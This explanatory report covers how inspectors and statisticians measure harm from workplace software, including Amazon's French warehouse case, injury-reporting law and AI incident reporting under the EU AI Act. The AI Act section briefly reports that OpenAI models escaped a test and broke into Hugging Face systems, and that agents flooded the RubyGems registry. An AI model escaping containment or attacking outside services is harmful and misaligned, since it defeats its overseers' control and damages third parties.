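Suppose an inspector visits a warehouse with 600 workers because one of them complains that the computer steals her breaks and then writes her up for being slow. The inspector can turn this complaint into two measurable questions. On what share of shifts did the payroll program deduct a break that the worker did not take? What share of write-ups followed a gap in scanning that the worker did not cause?

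She begins with the manager's list of the software in use, and can add to it from invoices, the programs staff can log in to, and what she sees on workers' screens. One listed product may contain several others. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, describe hiring systems in which different companies supply the program that reads the résumé, the model that ranks applicants and the underlying platform, while the employer chooses how to configure them.

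For each system, the inspector asks which decisions would change if its output changed, and then follows one real case from start to finish. For a write-up, a scanner records a gap, a program compares the gap with a limit, a supervisor sees an alert, and the personnel office sends a letter. Following the case shows her where a person could have intervened. It also reveals data used for a second purpose, such as scans that the company collects to track stock but also uses in weekly appraisals.

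Next the inspector establishes which version and settings were in use when the harm happened, since they may have changed before her visit. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that vendors keep updating these programs and retraining their models, while the rules are designed for yearly audits of a fixed system. If the employer has no record of changes, old payslips may help. If every payslip before 3 March shows breaks of varying length and every later one shows exactly 30 minutes, somebody probably switched on automatic deductions that day.

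The inspector draws a random sample of workers from the payroll, including agency staff and people who have left. If the manager chooses the sample, she is unlikely to hear about anyone the company dismissed. Leaving out agency staff can be just as bad. French officials who inspected two Amazon warehouses in 2019 found 2,714 employees and more than 3,000 temporary workers, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*.

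The inspector then matches the software's logs to the pay, injury and dismissal records, by worker and by time. A payroll entry may record a worker's break from 12:00 to 12:30, but if her scanner registered a parcel at 12:14, she was probably working. Records that an employer keeps for some other purpose are useful because nobody had a reason to alter them. Clocks in different systems can disagree by several minutes, so the inspector has to check them against an event that both systems recorded, such as the start of a shift. She should also list the records that fail to match, because a dismissed worker with no log may be the most important case in the sample.

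Interviews come after this, because the inspector can then ask about particular days. They take place out of the managers' sight and under the legal protections for private questioning. "What were you doing at 12:14 on the ninth?" will probably get a more useful answer than "Do you get your breaks?" Workers can also tell her about things that leave no record, such as a supervisor telling people to clock out and keep working. She should ask the supervisors how often they overrule an alert, and check their answers against the log.

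The inspector can also test the software on invented cases whose right answers she knows, as Saunders did with children whose ages he knew. For the payroll program, these might include a shift with no break, a shift that runs past midnight and one on the night the clocks change. She should include ordinary shifts too, to see whether the program also gets those wrong. For a hiring program, she can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the date of birth.

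A job applicant in the United States ran roughly this test herself. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) includes iTutor among 15 American cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, alleged that iTutor's recruiting software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. According to its complaint, one applicant was rejected when she gave her real date of birth, then was offered an interview when she sent the same application with a later date. iTutor settled the case.

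Test inputs are most reliable for simple rules like this one. A test copy may have different settings from the live system, so the inspector should also run some past cases through the copy and check whether its decisions match those in the log. An AI agent may give different answers to the same input, so she should run each case perhaps twenty times and report how often each answer comes up.

Finally, to preserve the evidence, she exports the logs, settings and test results, notes who took each copy and when, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. She gives the employer a duplicate and records who could have edited the originals. In the French inspection, several people at Amazon shared one account for the video surveillance software, which made it harder to trace who had done what.

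### Two calculations

At the warehouse, the payroll program made 120,000 automatic deductions last year. The inspector picks 400 of them at random, each from a different worker or former worker. On 46 of those shifts, the scanner was active during the supposed break. That is an apparent error rate of 11.5 per cent, with a margin of about 3 points either way. If each error cost half an hour's pay at £13 an hour, the workers lost about £90,000 over the year.

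The scanner can be wrong in both directions, though. Suppose interviews confirm 40 of the 46 cases and show that in the other six the worker took her full break a little late. Other people may have worked through their breaks without a scanner, for example by moving empty bins, so the inspector asks about 50 of the 354 shifts that looked clean and finds that three workers had no break. That rate of 6 per cent suggests about 21 more cases among all 354. The corrected error rate is (40 + 21)/400, or about 15 per cent, and the loss is nearly £120,000.

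The correction is rough because it depends on three cases. The true error rate among the clean-looking shifts could easily be from 1 to 17 per cent, which would put the overall rate between about 11 and 25 per cent. The inspector could demand back pay for the cases she has confirmed and interview more people before claiming the rest.

For a hiring program, the inspector can use the selection ratio from the American four-fifths rule, which divides one group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate and flags any result below 0.8. Suppose the warehouse's program passes 60 of 200 younger applicants, or 30 per cent, and 9 of 40 older ones, or 22.5 per cent. The ratio is 22.5/30, or 0.75, so the program is flagged. If one more older applicant had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83, and the program would not have been flagged.

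A margin of error for a ratio comes from this formula:

s = √((1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers who passed. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by e^(1.96s) gives the 95 per cent range. With s = √(0.775/9 + 0.7/60), or 0.31, the range runs from about 0.41 to 1.38. The program might pass older people at less than half the rate of the other group, or it might favour them.

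Small samples also produce false alarms. Even if the program treated both groups identically and passed 30 per cent of applicants on average, a sample of this size would give a ratio below 0.8 about one time in five. With ten times as many applicants, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. An inspector could get a larger sample by combining applicants from several employers, provided that they all used the same version of the program with the same settings.

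The four-fifths rule can mislead in the opposite way when samples are large. If a program passes 30 per cent of 20,000 younger applicants and 25.5 per cent of 4,000 older ones, the ratio is 0.85, which satisfies the rule. But the gap is far too wide to be chance, and about 180 more older applicants would have reached the next round at the younger group's pass rate. Chien and colleagues note that computer scientists have given the rule far more weight than the law does.

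The inspector also has to decide where in the process to measure. For example, a program that reads résumés might have a ratio of 0.9 and the ranking model that follows a ratio of 0.85. Each would pass an audit on its own, but applicants have to get through both, and the combined ratio of 0.765 (0.9 × 0.85) would fail.

### The French inspection of Amazon's warehouses

The French data protection authority, CNIL, has carried out one of the most detailed official inspections of algorithmic management so far. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), it began with press articles about Amazon's French warehouses, and several employees also complained. In November 2019, CNIL officials inspected Amazon's administrative offices and its warehouses at Lauwin-Planque and Montélimar. They were enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires a company to have a lawful reason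 for collecting personal data and to keep no more of it than it needs.

Each warehouse worker had a handheld scanner that gave instructions and recorded every scan while the worker received, stored, picked or packed goods. Amazon calculated 43 indicators from the scans. Three of them became the centre of the case:

- The "stow machine gun" recorded an error if a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the one before.
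- "Idle time" recorded any gap of ten minutes or more in scanning.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded gaps of one to ten minutes, at moments such as the start and end of a shift or a break.

Amazon supervisors could look up each worker's data for the previous 31 days. Wolters Kluwer reports that idle time appeared on their screens as a blue bar, and that Amazon sent a letter to workers who accumulated too much of it or whose weekly performance fell by more than 10 per cent. Disciplinary action sometimes followed.

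On 27 December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million. CNIL accepted that Amazon's business could justify the scanners but ruled that the three indicators were unlawful because they monitored workers too closely and workers could have to justify every short break. It also objected to Amazon keeping every detail for 31 days, since supervisors could manage with real-time data and weekly totals. The fine also covered Amazon's failure to inform temporary workers, as well as poor notices and security for its video cameras.

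Amazon defended the indicators, saying that scanning too fast suggested a worker had not checked an item properly and that idle time helped it find problems in the supply chain. SecurityWeek reported that Amazon nevertheless promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the idle-time limit from 10 to 30 minutes.

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three indicators were lawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* sets out the reasoning. The court found that the speed signal did not force anyone to work at a particular pace and applied to only one of the four scanner tasks. The idle-time indicator ignored shorter pauses and legally required breaks, and the latency indicator applied only just before and after scheduled breaks. But the court agreed with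 CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every indicator for 31 days. It reduced the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026) also records. Amazon had not contested the findings on temporary workers and cameras.

CNIL and the court largely agreed about what the scanners recorded but disagreed about how much this intruded on workers. CNIL's announcement describes "continuous pressure" but does not measure it. CNIL's officials could perhaps have counted how many alerts led to letters and how many gaps were trips to the toilet, or compared how often people took breaks at sites with different limits. These figures might not have changed the ruling, but they would have given the court something to weigh besides the design of the indicators.

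The case took just over six years from inspection to final ruling. Amazon had promised to loosen two practices that the court later found lawful, so the inspection may have led to more change than the judgment required.

### Software, target or manager

Amazon told the French officials that idle time usually had one of three causes: a technical fault, a worker who needed help with the task, or an unauthorised break. All three look the same on a supervisor's screen, but an inspector with the logs can often tell them apart. If forty scanners in one part of the building went idle in the same minute, the network probably failed. If one worker's gaps all fall in her first fortnight, she probably needed training. The inspector can then ask about the remaining gaps in interviews.

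A write-up may be unfair because the software measured wrongly, the employer set a harsh target, or a manager applied the target unevenly. The inspector needs to know which of these happened, since the remedy might be a repair by the vendor, a new setting or a new supervisor. She can identify the cause by changing one thing at a time.

Suppose the warehouse issued 60 write-ups in a month under a ten-minute limit on pauses. The inspector reruns the same month's logs with a 30-minute limit, and only 15 remain. The software counted correctly in both cases, so the other 45 came from the limit the employer chose. This probably overstates the effect a little, because people might take longer pauses if they knew the limit was 30 minutes. To see how much supervisors affect the outcome, she compares those who use the same program and limit. If one sends a letter after 18 of 20 alerts and another after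 4 of 20, much of the outcome depends on which supervisor a worker has.

To estimate how a faster pace affects injuries, an inspector has to compare groups of workers, because rerunning the logs cannot show who would have hurt their back at a slower pace. Suppose that injuries rose from 4 to 9 per 100 workers after a company raised its scanning target at one warehouse, and from 4 to 6 at a similar warehouse that kept the old target. If the two sites would otherwise have changed in the same way, the higher target added (9 − 4) − (6 − 4), or 3, injuries per 100 workers. With 300 workers at each site, that is only nine injuries, which could easily be chance.

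Comparing workers just either side of a cut-off could help to settle whether Amazon's write-ups for slowness led to the injuries that Project Soteria found after them, or whether workers in pain had already slowed down. Workers just inside the slowest five per cent, whom the system wrote up, worked at almost the same speed as those just outside it, and were presumably about as likely to have a sore back already. If those just inside got hurt more often afterwards, the write-up is the likely cause. One warehouse would have too few workers near the cut-off, so inspectors would need records from many sites.

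Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a résumé reader may be unbiased on its own but still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model and pass mark. Suppose the reader misses jobs listed in a second column, the model marks down gaps in employment, and the pass mark is 70. An applicant with a two-column résumé scores 68. She would have passed with a better reader, a model that penalized gaps less, or a pass mark of 65. The inspector can therefore report all three, and who controls each one, instead of singling out one as the cause.

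### When inspectors disagree

Judgements like these will vary from one inspector to the next, as the surgeons' minimum heights did. The best evidence on how much comes from a randomised experiment that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, ran with the health department of Seattle and King County (*Does Peer Review Work?*, 2017). The department randomly assigned half of its food inspectors to more than four months of peer review, in which pairs visited restaurants and other food businesses together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. Although both inspectors saw the same conditions, they disagreed 60 per cent of the time.

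Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that the two groups carried out alone. Peer review increased the number of violations that inspectors found and scored by 17 to 19 per cent, and it appeared to make inspectors more consistent with one another. Inspectors had probably been missing violations, although more citations do not necessarily mean more accurate inspections. The county made peer review a regular practice.

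An AI inspectorate should expect at least as much disagreement at first as King County had among its food inspectors, since they had a detailed code to work from. Two officials might easily disagree on whether a supervisor who clicked "approve" after four seconds had reviewed a dismissal. In King County, the disagreements showed which items of the code were hard to apply, and staff wrote guidance on those items in weekly sessions. A new service could base its training on disagreements in the same way, instead of guessing beforehand what its inspectors will find difficult.

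The service would also need to keep sending pairs of inspectors to some workplaces, perhaps one visit in ten, chosen at random. Each inspector should write down her findings before the two talk. The service should measure agreement only on the cases that at least one of them flagged, because overall agreement is misleading when harm is rare. Two inspectors who each flagged 5 per cent of cases at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90 per cent of them.

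Some of this checking is easier with software than in kitchens, because a second inspector can work through the preserved copy of the logs months later and see whether she reaches the same error rate. She cannot tell from the copy whether the first inspector overlooked a system or asked the wrong people, so some pairs of inspectors still have to visit in person.

The King County results also affect how the service reads its own statistics. If training makes inspectors find 18 per cent more violations, the share of workplaces with recorded harm will rise even if employers behave as before. The service could estimate how much of any rise comes from training by having newly trained inspectors re-examine a sample of the previous year's preserved files.

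## Duties to report accidents and AI incidents

Inspectors can visit only a small share of workplaces in a year, and complaints reveal only some of the harm in the rest. A reporting duty requires an employer or provider to tell an authority about an accident or incident even if nobody complains. Legislators who create this duty must decide who has to report, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, who receives it, what the recipient does with it, and what protects the people who report.

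### From accident notices to RIDDOR

The Factories Act 1844 gave a mill owner 24 hours to send a written notice to the certifying surgeon, the doctor who also examined the factory's child workers, if an accident kept a worker from returning by nine o'clock the next morning. The surgeon had to visit the factory, find out what had caused the injury and report to the inspector. The trigger was easy to check because it depended on whether the worker was back by nine. But it covered only sudden injuries, so it missed illnesses that developed slowly, such as lung disease from cotton dust.

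Half a century later, Daniel McAbee in Indiana had trouble getting employers to report accidents within 48 hours. According to the Department of Labor, he thought the reporting requirement was one of the most important parts of the factory act because it reminded employers that "the hand of authority" was over them. McAbee also said that workplaces with fewer than ten workers had more accidents in total than larger ones. It is unclear how he knew, since the smaller workplaces did not have to send him notices.

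American employers must tell OSHA about a death within 8 hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24. Those with more than ten workers, outside some low-risk industries, must also keep an injury log and enter within seven days any case that leads to death, time off, restricted work, a transfer, loss of consciousness or medical treatment beyond first aid. Employers may not punish workers for reporting an injury.

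History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* traces Britain's present reporting scheme in part to the Robens Report of 1972, an official inquiry into workplace safety that called for a "standard form of accident report". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, is responsible for the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations, known as RIDDOR, and explains how they work in its *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026). A "responsible person", usually the employer, must report deaths, certain listed injuries, and injuries that leave a worker unable to do normal work for more than seven days. They must also report some diseases once a doctor has diagnosed them, and "dangerous occurrences", which are listed events that could have killed or seriously injured someone. HSE sorts the reports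 by risk and passes them to the right authority, whose inspectors may give advice, issue a notice or recommend prosecution.

A report filed by an injured worker does not count, although HSE has a separate channel for workers' concerns. In *Consultation on proposals for the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences*, Haq complained on behalf of the Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, that workers have no independent way to check whether their employer has sent a report, and that many keep quiet for fear of retaliation. She wants workers to be able to report directly.

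HSE's proposals also show how a reporting trigger can fail. Diving companies must currently report some events only if they cause a "significant risk" of injury to a diver. HSE wants to delete this condition because it is subjective and companies often use it to avoid reporting. Lists of specific events have a different problem, which is that they go out of date. When water flooded a chamber where men were repairing a tunnelling machine in compressed air, they had to make an emergency decompression to escape, but the law did not require a report because the list covers mines but not tunnels. HSE proposes to add tunnels, falling objects, overturned construction plant and whipping hoses to the list, but nothing about software.

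### How many injuries go unreported

In 2025/26, British employers reported 58,298 non-fatal injuries to employees under RIDDOR. *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026) cites an estimate from the Labour Force Survey, a large household survey, that 688,000 workers suffered a non-fatal injury that year. The number of reports is about 8 per cent of that estimate, but this ratio greatly understates how well employers comply, because most of the injuries in the estimate were too minor for the law to require a report.

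A fairer comparison uses the figures for 2024/25, when HSE counted 59,219 employer reports against 124,000 injuries in the survey that led to more than seven days off work. That gives a reporting rate of 48 per cent, though the match is still rough, since the survey includes self-employed people and RIDDOR includes some severe injuries with shorter absences. HSE estimates that employers report about half of the injuries they should. Almost all deaths reach the authorities.

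Under-reporting can also distort the trend. The rate of injuries that employers report has gradually fallen, to 209 per 100,000 employees in 2024/25. The survey rate in each of the latest three years was about the same as in 2018/19. A minister who saw only the employers' reports would probably conclude that workplaces were still getting safer.

An older study, HSE's *An investigation of reporting of workplace accidents under RIDDOR* (2007), found even worse reporting. Researchers matched patients at the Royal Liverpool University Hospital with reports to HSE, and followed up the patients to learn how long they were off work. HSE had received reports of only 30 per cent of the accidents that should have been reported, with rates of 32 per cent for employees and 12 per cent for the self-employed. Time off was the main trigger for a report, and employers largely ignored major injuries and spells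 on lighter duties if the worker did not miss any work.

In the United States, private employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year for more than two decades, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). These figures come from an official survey that relies on employers' injury logs. A 2006 study by Kenneth Rosenman, a doctor at Michigan State University, and colleagues matched the survey's Michigan cases for 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other state and federal records. They calculated that the survey had missed 61 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses, or up to 68 per cent after allowing for cases missing from all the records. Other researchers who linked records in several states found smaller gaps.

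Employers can keep injuries out of the American log by limiting treatment. An injury that needs only first aid does not count, so the choice between a bandage and a stitch can decide whether a cut is recorded. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed health practitioners who treat workers. More than a third said employers or workers had pressured them to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to be recorded.

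### Estimating the missing cases

Inspectors can estimate how many injuries are missing with the method they would use for overlapping lists of employers, which statisticians call capture-recapture. Suppose that employers in a town report 120 injuries in a year, local clinics treat 80 injured workers, and 30 cases appear in both sets of records. The estimated total is

120 × 80 / 30 = 320

and employers reported 120 / 320, or 37.5 per cent. The clinic records work as a sample of all injuries. Employers reported 30 of the 80 cases in that sample, which is also 37.5 per cent, so their 120 reports are presumably the same share of the total. The two lists contain 170 different cases, which leaves about 150 that neither employers nor clinics recorded. With only 80 clinic cases, the margin of error on the reporting rate is about 11 points either way, so the total could be anywhere from about 250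 to 450.

The method again assumes that the two lists are independent, but a serious injury is more likely to appear on both. Suppose that 50 of the employers' reports and 50 of the clinic cases were serious, with 25 on both lists. The remaining 70 reports and 30 clinic cases were minor, with 5 on both. Estimating each group separately gives 50 × 50 / 25, or 100, serious injuries and 70 × 30 / 5, or 420, minor ones. The total is then 520 rather than 320, of which employers reported only 23 per cent, so the simple estimate overstated how fully employers report. Splitting the cases by severity corrects some of this error, but five overlapping minor cases are too few for a precise figure.

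The estimate will instead be too high if being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other. For example, some employers might treat and record injuries in their own first-aid rooms, while workers whose employers refuse to record anything go to the clinic. Fewer cases would then appear on both lists. Matching errors also raise the estimate. If misspelled names hide 5 of the 30 shared cases, it rises from 320 to 384.

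To check employers' records of other harms from software, inspectors would first have to find a second list of cases. A clinic may have a record of a warehouse worker's back injury, but not of an underpayment. Inspectors could use union casework, tribunal claims and calls to advice lines, but people who seek help are probably also more likely to have made their employer record the problem, and inspectors would need to allow for that.

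### What injury records revealed about warehouse robots

Researchers can learn things from even imperfect injury records that they could not learn from testing a machine. Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran studied more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. In some of the warehouses, robots did much of the walking and heavy lifting. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that these warehouses had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries than traditional ones, but 77 per cent more non-severe injuries. The researchers counted an injury as severe if it made someone miss work, such as a broken bone. Non-severe injuries were sprains, strains and repetitive motion problems that often put people on lighter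 duties but did not keep them at home.

Non-severe injuries rose especially sharply around Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. Those who worked with robots called the job less exhausting, but some had to pick items two to three times as fast as colleagues elsewhere.

Counting the two kinds of injury together would have hidden this. If a traditional warehouse had 100 of each, a robotic one would have 60 severe and 177 non-severe, or 237 in total instead of 200. An authority that counted only severe injuries would have judged the robots a clear success. RIDDOR might well give that impression. It covers injuries that put people on lighter duties for more than a week, but the Liverpool study found that employers seldom reported them.

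The same percentages could arise without any change in how often people get hurt. If robotic warehouses have more light work, a worker with a strained back might stay on there but go home from a traditional warehouse. Starting from 100 severe and 52 non-severe injuries, moving 40 people from sick leave to light work would cut recorded severe injuries by 40 per cent and raise non-severe ones by 77 per cent. The workers' accounts of a faster pace suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Records of the type of injury could help to settle the matter, since moving someone to light work doesn't change the type of injury they have.

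Amazon says its robotic sites had lower rates of recordable and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. These figures cover a later period, and the comparison does not account for differences in the sites' age, size or products. Marciniak cites research by Gihleb and colleagues that linked robots to lower injury rates, particularly in manufacturing. Factory robots may more often take over the dangerous task, while warehouse robots bring the next item to a person who then has to keep up.

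### The serious-incident duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report "serious incidents". Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
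- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. An employer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider first and then the authority. The table compares these duties with the American and British ones.

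| | US safety law | RIDDOR | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Employer | Employer, or whoever controls the premises | Provider |
| Trigger | Death, hospital admission, amputation, loss of an eye | Death, listed injuries, more than seven days unable to do normal work, some diseases, dangerous occurrences | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 8 or 24 hours | At once for the gravest cases, 15 days for over-seven-day injuries | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure or widespread breaches |
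| Recipient | OSHA | HSE, local authority, or rail or nuclear regulator | Market surveillance authority |
| What follows | Possible inspection | Sorting by risk, then possible investigation | Provider's investigation, and action by the authority |
| Protection | Ban on punishing workers who report injuries | Employment law on safety complaints | EU whistleblower law |

Few if any reports about workplace systems are likely to arrive soon. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a package that included a delay to the high-risk rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the package did little except give Brussels more time. The delay does not change Article 73, but a provider could argue that it has nothing to report until the rules for high-risk systems at work start in December 2027.

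Many workplace harms will fall outside the duty even after that date. If an employer's target causes the harm, the provider can say that its system did not malfunction. A strained shoulder may not qualify as serious harm. Most payroll errors breach wage law, and such breaches would be hard to fit under any of the four outcomes. The simplest payroll rules may not count as AI under the Act. Job loss is not one of the four outcomes. Stress would count only if it seriously damaged someone's health and the provider accepted that the system had caused it.

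Discrimination fits the definition better, because EU equality law protects a fundamental right. But a provider can only report a breach it knows about. It may never see who applied or who got the job, and the employer has little reason to check.

Providers can also read the definition narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office under Article 55, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models and uses the same definition. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Institute for Law & AI explains that harm to "property" seems to mean physical damage, so on a literal reading neither attack was serious. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do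 not bind companies or courts. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A payroll vendor could read the definition at least as narrowly.

Laws elsewhere require little reporting of AI incidents. Under California's law, developers of the most advanced models must report theft or loss of control of a model only if it has caused death or injury. They must report a model's deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the Institute calls a judgement that no developer can make with confidence. It recommends a list of observable events instead, much as HSE wants to do for divers. New York has a similar law that starts in 2027. As of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required reports of AI incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident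 Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that authorities collect reports of harm from AI, but its scope excluded AI's effects on labour.

### What the records of AI incidents show

Without official reports, researchers have turned to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Volunteers submit the cases, mostly from news stories, and editors review them. Three studies from 2026 used the database, and all three show that such a collection is far from a count of harm.

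In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to classify all 1,256 cases up to November 2025. The model classified 286 incidents, or 23 per cent, as having happened at work. The team had first tested it on 100 cases that two researchers had also classified, measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two researchers scored 0.79 with each other. The model scored 0.66 against their agreed answers, and 0.85 after the team rewrote its instructions. The second score probably overstates the model's agreement with the researchers, because the team tested the new instructions on the same 100 cases.

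The team then asked 202 workers and 197 developers which traits, such as being practical or imaginative, an AI system should have for particular tasks. They matched 214 of the incidents to these tasks. According to the model's output, in 179 of these (83 per cent) the system had shown a trait the workers did not want, and the incident would not have happened without it. The researchers attributed 74 per cent of the mismatches to developers because the surveyed developers preferred the unwanted trait. This is weak evidence for blaming developers, since those surveyed had not necessarily built the systems involved and the model inferred causes from news reports.

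The 286 incidents cover 13 years and the whole world, and many harmed clients or the public, as when a lawyer relied on false information from an AI system. By comparison, 688,000 workers were injured in a single year in Britain alone. Journalists are more likely to write about a dramatic failure than about a rota that leaves someone exhausted.

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and used automated text analysis to look for signs that companies had done what the AI Act and other frameworks expect. They found no evidence of a formal report in 83 per cent of the cases where they thought Article 73 was relevant. This does not show that providers broke the law, because the duty did not apply for nearly all of the period and reports to an authority are not normally public, as the researchers partly acknowledge.

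The same researchers found that companies had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. The rest came to light through users, journalists, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. Of the 24, 88 per cent showed at least partial compliance with the Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers counted how an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring. Companies that find and fix a fault quietly will also rarely appear in the database.

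Mengesha and colleagues explain why a rising number of reports can be misleading. The number depends on how many people the system affects, how often it harms them and how often someone reports the harm. Suppose that reported injuries in warehouses with software-set targets double in a year, from 50 to 100, while the number of workers there grows from 10,000 to 25,000. If employers report half of all injuries in both years, the true number rose from 100 to 200, but the rate fell from 10 to 8 per 1,000 workers. If they reported only a quarter in the first year and half in the second, the rate fell from 20 to 8. Mengesha and colleagues prefer to compare trends rather than totals, because a steady bias in reporting then matters less. But the bias will not be steady in the first years of a new duty, when reporting should be improving.

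The test case was chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all of these must have come from three entries that each covered many cases, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

### A duty for workplaces

Legislators could learn something about AI at work before December 2027 by changing existing reporting schemes. Injury forms could include a question about whether software set the worker's pace, tasks or shift. HSE's estimates for its proposed new categories of dangerous occurrence imply that each extra report costs businesses and authorities about £30 in total, so adding one question to an existing report should cost very little. However, HSE wants to shorten its form, and some employers will not know the answer.

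Harms other than injuries need their own reporting triggers, and HSE's trouble with diving companies suggests choosing events that an outsider can verify. For example, rules could require an employer to report when it corrects the pay of ten or more workers because of a software error. They could also require a provider to report when it fixes a fault that affected pay or rankings, and to name the customers whose systems had it. Inspectors would then learn about every employer with the faulty version from one report.

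Employers might respond to a reporting duty by not correcting mistakes. The Institute for Law & AI points to aviation, where reporting an incident can protect the reporter from sanctions. A labour inspectorate could similarly promise not to fine an employer that reports a pay error promptly and repays everyone in full. The promise should not cover deliberate underpayment or stop workers from claiming what they are owed.

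Workers and the provider's staff should also be able to report incidents directly and check whether the employer has reported them. Their reports would expose employers who stay silent, and the inspectorate could compare them with employers' reports to estimate how many incidents it is missing. Reporting duties would not reveal a biased hiring program that rejects people without their knowledge, because neither the applicant nor the employer sees anything to report. Inspectors would have to find those cases through random visits and tests of the software.

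## Surveys, statistics bureaus and workers' own data

Inspections and accident reports identify cases of harm, but a legislature also needs to know about the workplaces where nothing went wrong. Suppose inspectors visit 300 warehouses that time their workers with software and find unfair write-ups at 60 of them, or 20 per cent. If the rate is the same at warehouses where a supervisor does the timing, the software probably isn't the cause.

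A survey is usually the cheapest way to find the denominator, the total number of workplaces or workers among which cases occur. A telephone interviewer can reach several workplaces in the time an inspector takes to drive to one. Surveys can also be better at showing change over time. An inspectorate's own figures shift whenever it retrains its staff or picks different targets, and employers' injury reports can fall, as Britain's did, while the survey rate barely changes.

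The drawback is that people can tell an interviewer only what they know and are willing to admit.

### Booth, Eastman and Bowley

Charles Booth wanted to know how many Londoners were poor, but he had no right to enter anyone's home. From 1886 he and his assistants instead questioned the school board visitors, officials who enforced school attendance and kept notes on every family with school-age children. They put households into eight classes and counted the bottom four as poor. In the East End and Hackney, about 35 per cent of people were poor by this measure. To save time, Booth classified whole streets in the rest of London, and he arrived at a figure of about 31 per cent for the city as a whole.

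The visitors' notes did not cover households without schoolchildren, so Booth assumed that these had the same mix of rich and poor as the others. Families with young children tend to have the least money to spare, so his estimate of poverty is more likely to be too high than too low. He checked the visitors' accounts with police, clergy and charity workers, who were also outsiders.

Some people know as much about software at work as the school visitors knew about poverty. An accountant who runs the payroll for 200 small firms knows which of them deduct lunch breaks automatically. Interviewing fifty such accountants would give officials a rough picture within weeks, although it would leave out firms that run their own payroll.

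The Russell Sage Foundation funded the Pittsburgh Survey, a study of life and labour in the steel city. Crystal Eastman, a lawyer working on the survey, began by using the coroner's records to list every death at work in Allegheny County in the twelve months from July 1906. She found 526. Her team then looked for the families, employers and witnesses to learn how each death happened. Injuries were far more numerous, so for those she used three months of hospital records.

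Eastman sorted the deaths by industry, physical cause and responsibility. The dead included 195 steelworkers, 125 railwaymen and 71 miners. A mill superintendent had told her that 95 per cent of accidents came from the carelessness of the man who got hurt. In *Work-Accidents and the Law* (1910), she attributed far fewer deaths to the victims and a substantial share to their employers. Her judgements about blame are open to argument, but anyone could check her count. She also found that more than half the families of married men who died received $100 or less from the employer.

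Even with a complete count of deaths, comparing the danger of two industries requires the number of workers in each. If the county's steel mills employed 70,000 men and its mines 20,000, the death rate was about 2.8 per thousand in steel and 3.6 per thousand in mining, although nearly three times as many steelworkers died.

Eastman could get a full count of deaths because a coroner recorded them whether or not the employer wanted it. Nobody records every dismissal that began with a software alert. The nearest equivalent may be unemployment benefit claims, which often give a reason for the job loss.

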